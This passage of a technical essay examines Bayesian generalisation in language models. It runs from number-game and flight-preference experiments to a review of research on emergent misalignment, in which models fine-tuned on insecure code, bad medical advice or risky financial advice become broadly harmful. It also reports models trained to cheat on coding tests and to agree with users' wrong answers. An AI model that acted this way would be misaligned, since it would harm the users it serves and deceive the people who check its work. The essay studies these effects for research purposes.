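| Full model, half the prior on rules | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Size term removed | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the most probable explanation instead of averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores priors and picks the explanation with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The versions with a part removed used fixed settings, so they are best compared with the first row. Removing the size term clearly worsened the fit to o1-mini, from 0.56 to 0.65, but not the fit to people, which went from 0.36 to 0.33. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect, since people, rather than o1-mini, show the suspicious-coincidence effect.

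### Why the size term fits the narrower learner

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the only example is 15 and three explanations are equally plausible beforehand: "only 15", "between 10 and 20" and "odd". They allow 1, 11 and 50 numbers, respectively. With the size term, "only 15" has a posterior probability of 0.90, and the learner accepts 17 with probability 0.10. Without the size term, each explanation keeps a probability of one third, and the learner accepts 17 with probability 0.67 because two of the three allow it.

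The size term therefore makes the Bayesian model very cautious after one example. O1-mini was even more cautious, so removing the term moved the Bayesian model's predictions away from o1-mini's answers. People generalised from one example, so the term may have made the predictions of their answers somewhat worse for short groups. It should improve those predictions for groups of four, because without it "odd" and "ends in 3" would remain equally plausible after 93, 43, 83 and 53. The table averages over groups of one to four numbers, so gains in the long groups could cancel losses in the short ones.

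The version that picks the explanation with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best. Since the likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ, this version always picks the smallest explanation that fits, which makes it equivalent to Tenenbaum's MIN. After one example, it picks the range that contains only that number. Most of its advantage came from the groups with one example.

Bazigaran and Sohn infer that o1-mini relies on likelihood and neglects priors, perhaps because it doesn't consider several explanations at once. But a model that merely repeats what it has seen would also give these answers after one example, much as Cui and Yu found with coin flips. The result therefore shows that o1-mini's answers were narrow, but not whether the size principle contributed to that.

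The same table gives reason for caution about the rule bias of 1.0, which is the best setting of a model that fits o1-mini poorly. Even with that setting, the full model fitted o1-mini worse (0.49) than the version that always picks the smallest explanation (0.42), and that version needs one-number ranges to reproduce the answers to single examples.

The other models Bazigaran and Sohn tested were less systematic. DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept to the examples it had seen. Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly every number, as Padmanabhan and colleagues also found.

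### Newer models in the number game

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 psychology experiments. In the text-only experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The answers of one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers, after a standard correction for sample size.

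In one experiment, the number game, two of 11 people accepted 41 after seeing 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, with the explanation that all the numbers were odd. This case is not typical, because Wu and colleagues picked it for the strong disagreement between models and people. They interpret the result to mean that models adopt the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between rules and similarity.

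By size alone, "between 15 and 39" is a better explanation than "odd". It allows 25 numbers instead of 50, so three examples favour it by 2³, or 8, to 1. It excludes 41, but slightly wider ranges also fit the examples, and most of them include 41. If the 33 mathematical properties share half of the prior and all possible ranges share the other half equally, a learner that averages over them accepts 41 with a probability of about 0.88. This ideal learner's answer is closer to the models' than to people's, though for a different reason. An even number such as 30 would have been a better test, since the same learner accepts it with a probability of about 0.85 while "odd" rules it out.

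Across the whole collection, the models' answers also varied less than people's. When Wu and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as those of different people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. We would expect this from a learner that picks one explanation instead of averaging over several. However, the human answers came from different people, and if each person were certain of a different rule, their average would still look like hedging.

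Asking the model to predict how people's answers would be distributed gave a better match than repeating the question. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the typical mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 when it predicted the distribution and 0.29 when the question was repeated. Repeated answers are therefore a poor measure of how uncertain a model expects people to be.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to behave as if it weighed size against priors, though ordinary training on text doesn't reliably produce this. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a transformer trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model of the number game. Its predictions were very similar to those of Tenenbaum's model, and after further training on human answers, it predicted people's answers better than his model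 did.

### Simple rules and ambiguous examples

The number game uses only positive examples, but prompts often contain both positive and negative ones, and their labels may fit more than one feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) is an early study of this problem. Its underspecified demonstrations correspond to ambiguous pairs, so a model's answers to new cases depend on which feature it favored before seeing the examples.

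One such preference might be for simple rules. In *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) taught models an invented word, "bnik", using prompts with ten positive and ten negative examples each. In one example, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and the question is whether that counts as "bnik" of the apples. The hidden rule could be as simple as "fewer than 5" or combine several conditions. Wang measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators, such as "greater than" or "and", in its shortest statement.

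Accuracy fell as the rules became more complex. Between rules with one operator and rules with five, it dropped from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, both 2024 models. The trend was similar in all four models tested. However, each model's correlation between complexity and accuracy was calculated from just five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

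A prior that favours short descriptions would produce this pattern. But a rule with five operators is also harder to apply once a learner knows it, so some errors may come from applying the rule rather than finding it. The experiment shows which rules models learn easily, but it doesn't test which rule they adopt when two fit the examples, as a conflict pair would.

Statement length also doesn't account for some differences in accuracy. Wang found that another model, K2-65B, was more accurate on "more than" a given proportion than on "less than" it, although both rules have the same number of operators. People also find "less than" harder. One proposed reason is that they treat it as "not more than", which would make it the longer rule. As with the "budget American" label in the shop, how simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

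### Inferring what a traveller wants

Flight bookings are closer to the shopper's case, because the examples are choices and the explanations are preferences. In the task that Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used, a simulated traveller chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The model recommends one first and then learns which one the traveller wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller picks the flight o with the highest value of

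$$r(o) = \theta_1\phi_1(o) + \theta_2\phi_2(o) + \theta_3\phi_3(o) + \theta_4\phi_4(o)$$

Here φ is the flight's score on a feature, from 0 to 1, and θ is how much the traveller likes high values of that feature. Each θ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so four features give 5⁴ = 625 possible travellers, or 624 without the one whose θs are all 0.

An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 travellers equally probable. After each round, it rules out every traveller who would have chosen another flight. The likelihood of a choice is 1 if a traveller would make it and 0 otherwise, with no term for size. The task therefore tests elimination and priors, and success at it wouldn't show that a model follows the size principle.

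The paper gives an example of how ambiguous such choices can be. In the first round, the traveller chooses a 4-hour nonstop flight for $750 over a 7-hour trip with one stop for $370 and a 10-hour trip with two stops for $100. In the second, the traveller chooses a flight of 5 hours 5 minutes for $370 over one that is 15 minutes longer for $290 and a much longer one for $150. Both choices fit either a traveller who wants short flights or one who wants expensive flights, and the ideal assistant, with its equal priors, has no reason to prefer the first explanation.

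Qiu and colleagues tested how well the models predicted this traveller's choices among new flights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. After five rounds, the ideal assistant was right 81% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51% and Gemma 2 9B 37%. People who took the assistant's role reached 47%. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round. These models, too, are from 2024 or early 2025.

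Asking Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step made little difference, and neither did describing the flights in plain numbers or extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Even when the prompt included the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, the model recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Part of its difficulty was therefore in applying the preferences, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model failed to infer them.

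Another test supports this. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from the ratings. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not help Qwen 2.5 7B. At least some models had learned more about the traveller than their recommendations showed.

### A good prior that hardly changes

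When 500 real people took the traveller's role, the untrained models did well from the start but still did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to preferences most people share, such as for cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

A learner with a reasonable prior behaves this way if it hardly updates that prior. The prior is enough for a typical customer, but the model will keep offering cheap flights to a customer who repeatedly pays more for short ones, however many choices the prompt contains. This weakness showed up with the simulated travellers because half of those who cared about price preferred expensive flights. It could easily be missed if accuracy were averaged over ordinary users.

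### Training a model to learn from choices

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated traveller, to change how the models learn from choices. The models still had to infer a new traveller's preferences from the prompt.

In one version of the training conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it made the same recommendations as the ideal Bayesian assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds for flights and for two tasks that were not part of the training.

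| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
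| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Bayesian guesses, even when wrong, were better training material than right answers because they depend only on information that the model also has. The model can therefore learn how a guess follows from the earlier choices. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates what the traveller wants, so the right answer looks random to the model.

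With unlimited data, a model trained on the true choices should learn much the same thing, because the best way to predict them is to work out how probable each preference is. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more conversations, so the advantage may not disappear quickly in practice.

The shopping results are the most relevant to real preference data because they involve real products with long descriptions, for which it would be hard to list all the possible preferences. The models had learned something more general than a formula for flights, although training directly on shopping conversations worked even better.

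With real travellers, models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the ideal assistant. Real people sometimes choose against their stated preferences. An assistant that gives each choice a likelihood of 0 or 1 permanently rules out the right explanation after one such choice, while the trained models apparently tolerated some inconsistency.

### What the trained models use

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the same models in more detail, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often a model recommended the same flight as the ideal assistant, whether or not the traveller wanted it. Agreement was 84% for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 69% for the one trained on true choices. The untrained model's agreement was near the 33% expected by chance.

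Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as should be the case for a Bayesian learner. In the word-learning experiments, by contrast, order had a large effect on people. But the trained models were too confident. The one trained on Bayesian guesses gave its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74, while the ideal assistant gave its own recommendation 0.46.

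Because agreement in behaviour doesn't show how a model arrives at its recommendation, Tsvilodub and colleagues used *probes*, simple formulas for reading a quantity from the activity inside the network. From about the middle layers on, the probes recovered estimates of the traveller's preferences from both trained models, but not from the untrained one. Before the last round, the estimates were closer to the ideal assistant's in the model trained on Bayesian guesses than in the one trained on true choices. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, their divergences from the ideal were 0.25 and 0.40.

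A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so they also changed the estimates directly. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the traveller strongly preferred low prices, for example, and blended the average into the model's activity during a new conversation. If the model uses this estimate, its recommendation should change whenever the ideal assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The score averages the success rates for these two kinds of cases, so a model that ignored the change would get 0.50.

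The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the model trained on true choices scored 0.52. Random changes of the same strength had almost no effect. The edit worked only when it covered several layers and many positions in the text, which suggests that the estimate isn't stored in a single place in the network. In the upper layers, the probes could still detect the preferences, but changing them there no longer affected the recommendation.

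The low score of 0.52 doesn't prove that the second model doesn't use its estimates, because Tsvilodub and colleagues had chosen the layers and positions that worked best for the first. In another test, which avoids this problem, they used the ideal assistant's formula to calculate the best flight from the preferences that the probes had read from each model. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the one trained on true choices. The model trained on true choices therefore contained information about the traveller that its recommendations did not fully use.

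## Which explanation a model adopts when trained on the examples

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to be better at inferring preferences from a prompt. Developers more often use fine-tuning to teach the preferences themselves, which then carry over into every later conversation. When all the examples come from one field, they don't establish whether the preferences apply elsewhere, so the model's behaviour in other fields shows which scope it learned.

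Researchers have studied this most closely with harmful behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against the interests or intentions of the people it serves. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The training data fit both "writes insecure code" and "does harm in general", and the model moved part of the way towards the broader explanation.

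### Forcing a narrow solution

The model may have been unable to learn the narrow behaviour alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

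They first tried to confine the behaviour to medicine by mixing in good advice from other fields. The model still became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. With a smaller share of bad advice, it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well.

They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

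The first term is the usual training loss on the bad medical answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and original models' predictions on questions from other fields, which is zero if the predictions are identical. λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
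|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted one to twelve with good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became generally misaligned once Soligo and colleagues scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers. The comparisons below use only narrow models that stayed narrow when their weight changes were scaled up.

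### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in three setups, ranging from a single list of numbers added to the network's internal activity to a larger set of adjustable weights. They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller *norm*, the overall size of the change in the weights.

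To test stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights x:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

Here y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much noise they added. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training them. The models reverted to the general solution.

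The difference in training loss is puzzling, because both explanations predict the same answers to medical questions. One conjecture is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and occasionally gets it wrong. Suppose it classifies 95% of the training questions correctly, and gives the recorded bad answer a probability of 0.7 on those and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is then 0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 6.91, or 0.68. A model that is harmful everywhere and always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss of only 0.51. The narrow model predicts most answers better, but its rare mistakes give it a higher average loss.

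However, language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, and a narrow model could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming harmful in general. Nobody has yet shown that such mistakes explain the difference.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for a narrow solution, but by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so incomplete learning does not fully explain the broad behaviour.

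### Where the bad advice came from

GPT-4o wrote the bad medical advice under a short instruction that asked for subtle misalignment and stressed that it should be narrow and plausible. A model may learn something like that instruction more easily than "misbehave, but only about medicine". If so, the general solution is close to the process that produced the data, and the result is weaker evidence about how models generalise from naturally occurring examples.

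Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on the most downvoted human-written answers, whose writers had not followed a common instruction. These models also became broadly misaligned, but so, to a lesser degree, did models trained on the most upvoted answers to the same questions. Some of the change therefore came from something other than the quality of the answers, perhaps because fine-tuning weakened the models' earlier safety training.

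### What the result means for the size principle

Soligo and colleagues found a bias towards broad explanations when the data fit a narrow and a broad one equally well. Bad medical advice fits both "gives bad advice about medicine" and "gives bad advice about everything", just as choices among cheeses fit both thrift about cheese and thrift in general. A learner that follows the size principle could have the same bias, so a preference for the general solution need not contradict the principle.

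Only prompts on which the explanations allow different numbers of answers could provide evidence against the size principle. The cheese demonstrations would qualify if each answer is a random pick from the shop's four cheap American cheeses, since "cheap" also allows two imports. A hundred such answers favour "cheap and American" over "cheap" by more than 10^17 to 1. It would count against the size principle if a model kept recommending the imports a third of the time however many examples it saw.

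The experiment would need a control, since the model might be unable to learn the distinction. If it stopped recommending the imports after we added them to the training examples as rejected answers, we would know that it could represent "cheap and American" but had not inferred it from the accepted answers alone.

Soligo and colleagues did get a narrow model without the penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples. This worked with about four examples when they trained the smallest set of adjustable weights, and with 15 to 25 when they trained a larger set. More examples made the model generalise more broadly, whereas in the number game they make people generalise more narrowly. Bayes' rule allows for both. Four questions are consistent with "misbehave on these particular questions", but a wider variety of questions rules that out, just as pictures of other breeds ruled out "Dalmatian".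 However, the models trained on so few examples gave bad advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they are a poor guide to normal training.

### Ease of expression as a prior

The bias towards broad scope may come from a prior that reflects how easily a network's weights can express each behaviour. One can define this prior as the probability that randomly chosen weights would produce the behaviour. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that this prior strongly favours simple behaviours, with the probability falling exponentially as a behaviour's description gets longer. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a study that found the same bias towards simplicity in small networks, and points out that Bayes' rule doesn't justify such a prior but only shows where the learner's assumptions are.

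Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, which changes what counts as simple. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), earlier training can shorten the description of some solutions. A model trained on many texts about villains may already have a compact representation of harmful behaviour. "Harmful" is then a short explanation, and "harmful, but only about medicine" is longer because it adds a condition. If that condition takes ten more binary digits to state, the prior favours the general explanation by 1,024 (2^10) to 1.

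Some of the evidence fits this reading. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful data sets learned the same internal representation of general misalignment, and that this representation affected predictions of ordinary text more than the narrow one did. Safety examples can also have broad effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on just two kinds of safety example, harassment and illegal activity, also made models safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data.

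"Easy to express" can mean needing only a small change in the weights or only a small change in behaviour. The general solution needs a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one, but it changes the original model's predictions about twice as much, even on medical questions. A prior that favoured small changes in behaviour would therefore favour the narrow solution, so if ease of expression acts as a prior, it must refer to the size of the change in the weights.

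Even so, the bias can't be a prior in the strict sense, because the model still became misaligned in general when Soligo and colleagues mixed in good advice. Suppose a sixth of the examples are bad medical advice and the rest are good advice from other fields. The narrow explanation predicts every example's quality with certainty. The best a general explanation can do is to predict bad advice a sixth of the time in every field, which gives six typical examples a probability of (5/6)^5 × 1/6, or 0.067. Every six examples therefore favor the narrow explanation by about 15 to 1, and sixty favor it by more than 500 billion to 1. Almost no prior could outweigh that evidence, so fine-tuning had not found the explanation that Bayes' rule would pick, and part of the bias must lie in how training searches for an explanation.

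### How a local change spreads through shared weights

Training changes weights, and the same weights affect many answers. Suppose a simple model scores products by adding up weighted features. One feature, "cheap", has the value s for every cheap product, and another, "cheap cheese", has the value 1 for cheap cheeses only. Training on cheese has to raise the score of cheap cheeses by 1. If the weights of the two features change by a and b, the score rises by the required amount whenever sa + b = 1.

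*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a linear model like this one, it finds the solution with the smallest norm:

$$a = \frac{s}{s^2+1}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{s^2+1}$$

The score of a tin of cheap beans then rises by sa = s²/(s² + 1), although no training example mentions beans. If s = 1, it rises half as much as the cheese's score. If s = 3, because the model represents cheapness in general more strongly, it rises by 0.9. A narrow solution, with a = 0 and b = 1, fits the cheese data equally well, but at s = 3 its norm is 1 instead of about 0.32. Soligo and colleagues' narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm too.

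Bayes' rule gives the same answer here if the learner's priors for a and b are normal distributions centred on zero with the same spread. The model then tends to use the features it already represents strongly. But the example can't explain why the narrow models reverted. With squared error as the loss, the narrow solution would already fit perfectly, so further training wouldn't change it. In the real models, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the general one, so training could still reduce the loss.

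Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that such spread is unavoidable under certain conditions. They measure *spillover* as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on other inputs. Up to a constant factor, it is at least

$$\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here r₀ is the list of errors that training has to correct, and σ_max measures how strongly the weights affect the training outputs. The overlap γ measures how strongly the weight changes that matter for the training examples also affect the outputs for the other inputs, in the direction where this effect is weakest. In the shop with s = 3, γ is 2.85 and σ_max is 3.16. For a required change of 1, the fraction is 0.9, which equals the rise in the beans' score.

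Their experiments used linear models and very small neural networks. Spillover depended on the overlap, and neither small weight changes nor distance between the inputs prevented it. In one set of experiments, spillover grew as the other inputs moved further from the training examples. The theorem assumes squared error and few training examples, and its guarantee weakens as the number of examples increases, so it doesn't establish what happens in a large language model trained on thousands of conversations. It also doesn't rule out narrow solutions, because adding a penalty on changes elsewhere, as Soligo and colleagues did, alters the objective that the proof assumes.

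A change that spreads through shared weights may not affect all of a model's behavior. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on good advice that would be bad advice in another setting. For example, they taught models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked about the private data of app users. Depending on the model, the rate of misaligned answers to the privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2%.

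Before training, the networks represented the research and privacy questions in similar ways, and training shifted both representations in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. A learned behaviour can therefore apply to far less than everything. In the privacy task, adding 50 good answers about private data to 1,000 training examples was enough to return misalignment to its original level. This is much closer to how a Bayesian learner would respond to counterexamples than the result of mixing good advice into medical training.

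### The context in which a model learns

Developers often place the same instruction, or *system prompt*, before every training example. It might tell the model to be a helpful assistant or to play a role. Because the instruction never varies, the data don't show whether the behaviour depends on it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far behaviours spread beyond the instruction under which a model learned them. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show each of four behaviours under each of 15 instructions, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They defined the *narrowness* of a behaviour as

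$$\Delta = B_{\text{training context}} - \text{average of } B_{\text{other contexts}}$$

where B is usually how often the model shows the behaviour. In one test, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of its answers under that instruction and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a *default persona*, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour in other roles. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far an instruction moves the model from this default. They averaged the network's internal activity over 10,000 web texts, with and without the instruction, and calculated the distance between the two averages. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the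 four behaviours.

In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, behaviours learned far from the default persona, for instance while playing an amnesiac or an alchemist's artificial creature, tend to stay in that role, while behaviours learned close to the default tend to spread. In their abstract, they write the opposite, that narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default persona, which would mean that behaviours learned in the ordinary assistant role stay there.

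They also changed the distance directly by training Qwen3-4B to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" instruction as it would with no instruction. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same instruction. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and the narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, although distance isn't the whole explanation. Moving the mentor towards a "competitor" role left it further from the default than moving it towards an "angel" role, yet goblin mentions spread more widely with the competitor role.

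A Bayesian learner could show the same pattern, since an odd role is a plausible reason for odd behaviour. But the results fit less well with a simple version of the prior, in which adding any easily recognised condition makes an explanation only slightly less probable. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a different fixed line before each data set. A string of digits identifies the training context as reliably as a strange role does, yet misaligned answers were only 8 points more common with the digits than under other instructions, compared with 39 points for the role. The effect seems to depend on whether the instruction changes the character the model plays.

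*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao and other colleagues, June 2026) instead attributes the spread to tokens that prompts share. A *token* is a word, part of a word or marker that the model reads as one unit. Every chat prompt includes the same formatting, such as the markers that open the assistant's turn. If training ties a behaviour to these markers, any later prompt that contains them can trigger it.

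The persona experiments also offer some support for this idea. Zhao and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at chosen tokens with the activity of the untrained model. This had more effect at the instruction's tokens when the behaviour had stayed narrow, and at the markers that open the assistant's turn when it had spread. In one model that had learned to cheat on coding tests as a helpful assistant, replacing the activity at these markers in a single layer cut the cheating from 72% to 46%. The default persona may have its influence at these markers, in which case the two accounts describe the same mechanism.

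### Where the accounts predict different results

The accounts agree that a behaviour learned in the ordinary assistant role will often spread. They differ on what would change how far.

| Account | The behaviour should spread further when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expression as a prior | A general solution needs a smaller weight change than a conditional one | Models reliably choose the narrow solution although the general one is easier and fits equally well |
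| Default persona | The training context is close to the default persona | Behaviours learned far from the default spread just as widely |
| Shared prompt tokens | New prompts share more tokens with the training prompts | Removing the shared tokens makes no difference |
| Overlap in the weights | Training and other prompts depend on the same weight changes | Strong overlap but little change elsewhere |
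| Inference about the author | The examples suggest a generally harmful author | Changing the apparent motive or the variety of the harmful examples makes no difference |

The last row is the most Bayesian. A model trained on bad advice might infer what kind of author would write it, then imitate that author on every topic. Betley and colleagues found early support for this. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but most of it disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so that it no longer suggested a malicious author.

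Later results are less clear. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first step of training pushed the model more towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the unexplained code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the course material 4.5 to 8.0%. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a larger model trained on the course material was misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

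Bad advice in four fields is better evidence of a harmful author than the same amount in one, so the inference account predicts that it will cause more misalignment. Nadaf kept the total amount of text fixed and compared a model trained on all four fields with a combination of four separately trained ones. Training on the fields together made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable than the combination did, but the extra effect was only about a tenth of the total. It reversed when Nadaf also counted how much more probable the good answers had become. When another model judged the answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four fields, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but the difference was not statistically reliable. These results come from a single model and support the inference account only weakly.

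Counterexamples, meaning good examples from other fields, can distinguish a strict prior from a bias in training. If the narrow and general explanations predict the bad examples equally well, a Bayesian learner should need the same number of good examples however many bad ones it sees. If the general explanation fits each bad example slightly better, as Soligo and colleagues found, the number of good examples needed should grow with the number of bad ones. Existing experiments varied the proportions but don't settle which is the case. Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisonous fish recipes with a larger number of safe recipes without fish. Their models answered ordinary questions normally but gave some misaligned answers about fishing trips and the maritime industry. They had learned a condition for giving misaligned answers, which Soligo and colleagues' models did not learn from mixed data,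 but the two experiments used different models, topics and proportions.

Such differences make it hard to choose between the accounts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for each account comes from different data, models and training methods. They trained eight models on 13 data sets using one procedure and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. "Harmful in general" may therefore cover several explanations.

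Superficial features of the data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

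## Building choices that separate the candidate explanations

A model is less likely to learn the wrong explanation when only the intended one fits its data, regardless of how it chooses when several fit. A designer can rule out the other explanations by choosing the right pairs of options. The same method works for finding out what a shopper values, where the shopper makes the choices, and for teaching a model a known value, where the designer writes them.

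### Tabulating the predictions

The designer first writes down what each explanation predicts for every pair of options that could go into the data. Suppose the shopper in the shop with a hundred products follows their true value 90% of the time. An explanation that favours one option gives that option a probability of 0.9, and an explanation that favours neither gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probability that the shopper takes the first option.

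| First option | Second option | Cheap | American | Cheap and American | Only these four cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four cheeses | Expensive import | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expensive American | Cheap import | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the four cheeses | Expensive American | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expensive American | Expensive import | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the four cheeses | Cheap import | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
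| Cheap import | Expensive import | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the four cheeses | Cheap American beans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first row is an ambiguous pair. Its four likelihoods are equal, so it doesn't help the designer distinguish between these explanations. It can still count against explanations outside the table. For example, "prefers expensive things" predicts the opposite choice, so the odds of that explanation fall by a factor of 9 each time the shopper takes the cheese.

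In the second row, "cheap" and "American" predict opposite choices. If the shopper takes the expensive American product, the learner multiplies the priors by 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.06, 0.27, 0.045 and 0.005. It then divides each result by their total, 0.38.

| Choices so far | Cheap | American | Cheap and American | Only these four cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of ambiguous pairs | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
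| One expensive American product over a cheap import | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Two such choices | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The main alternative to "American" is now "cheap and American", with odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of "American". No pair can make these two predict opposite choices, because every product that fits "cheap and American" also fits "American". To separate them, the designer has to use a pair for which only one of them predicts a choice.

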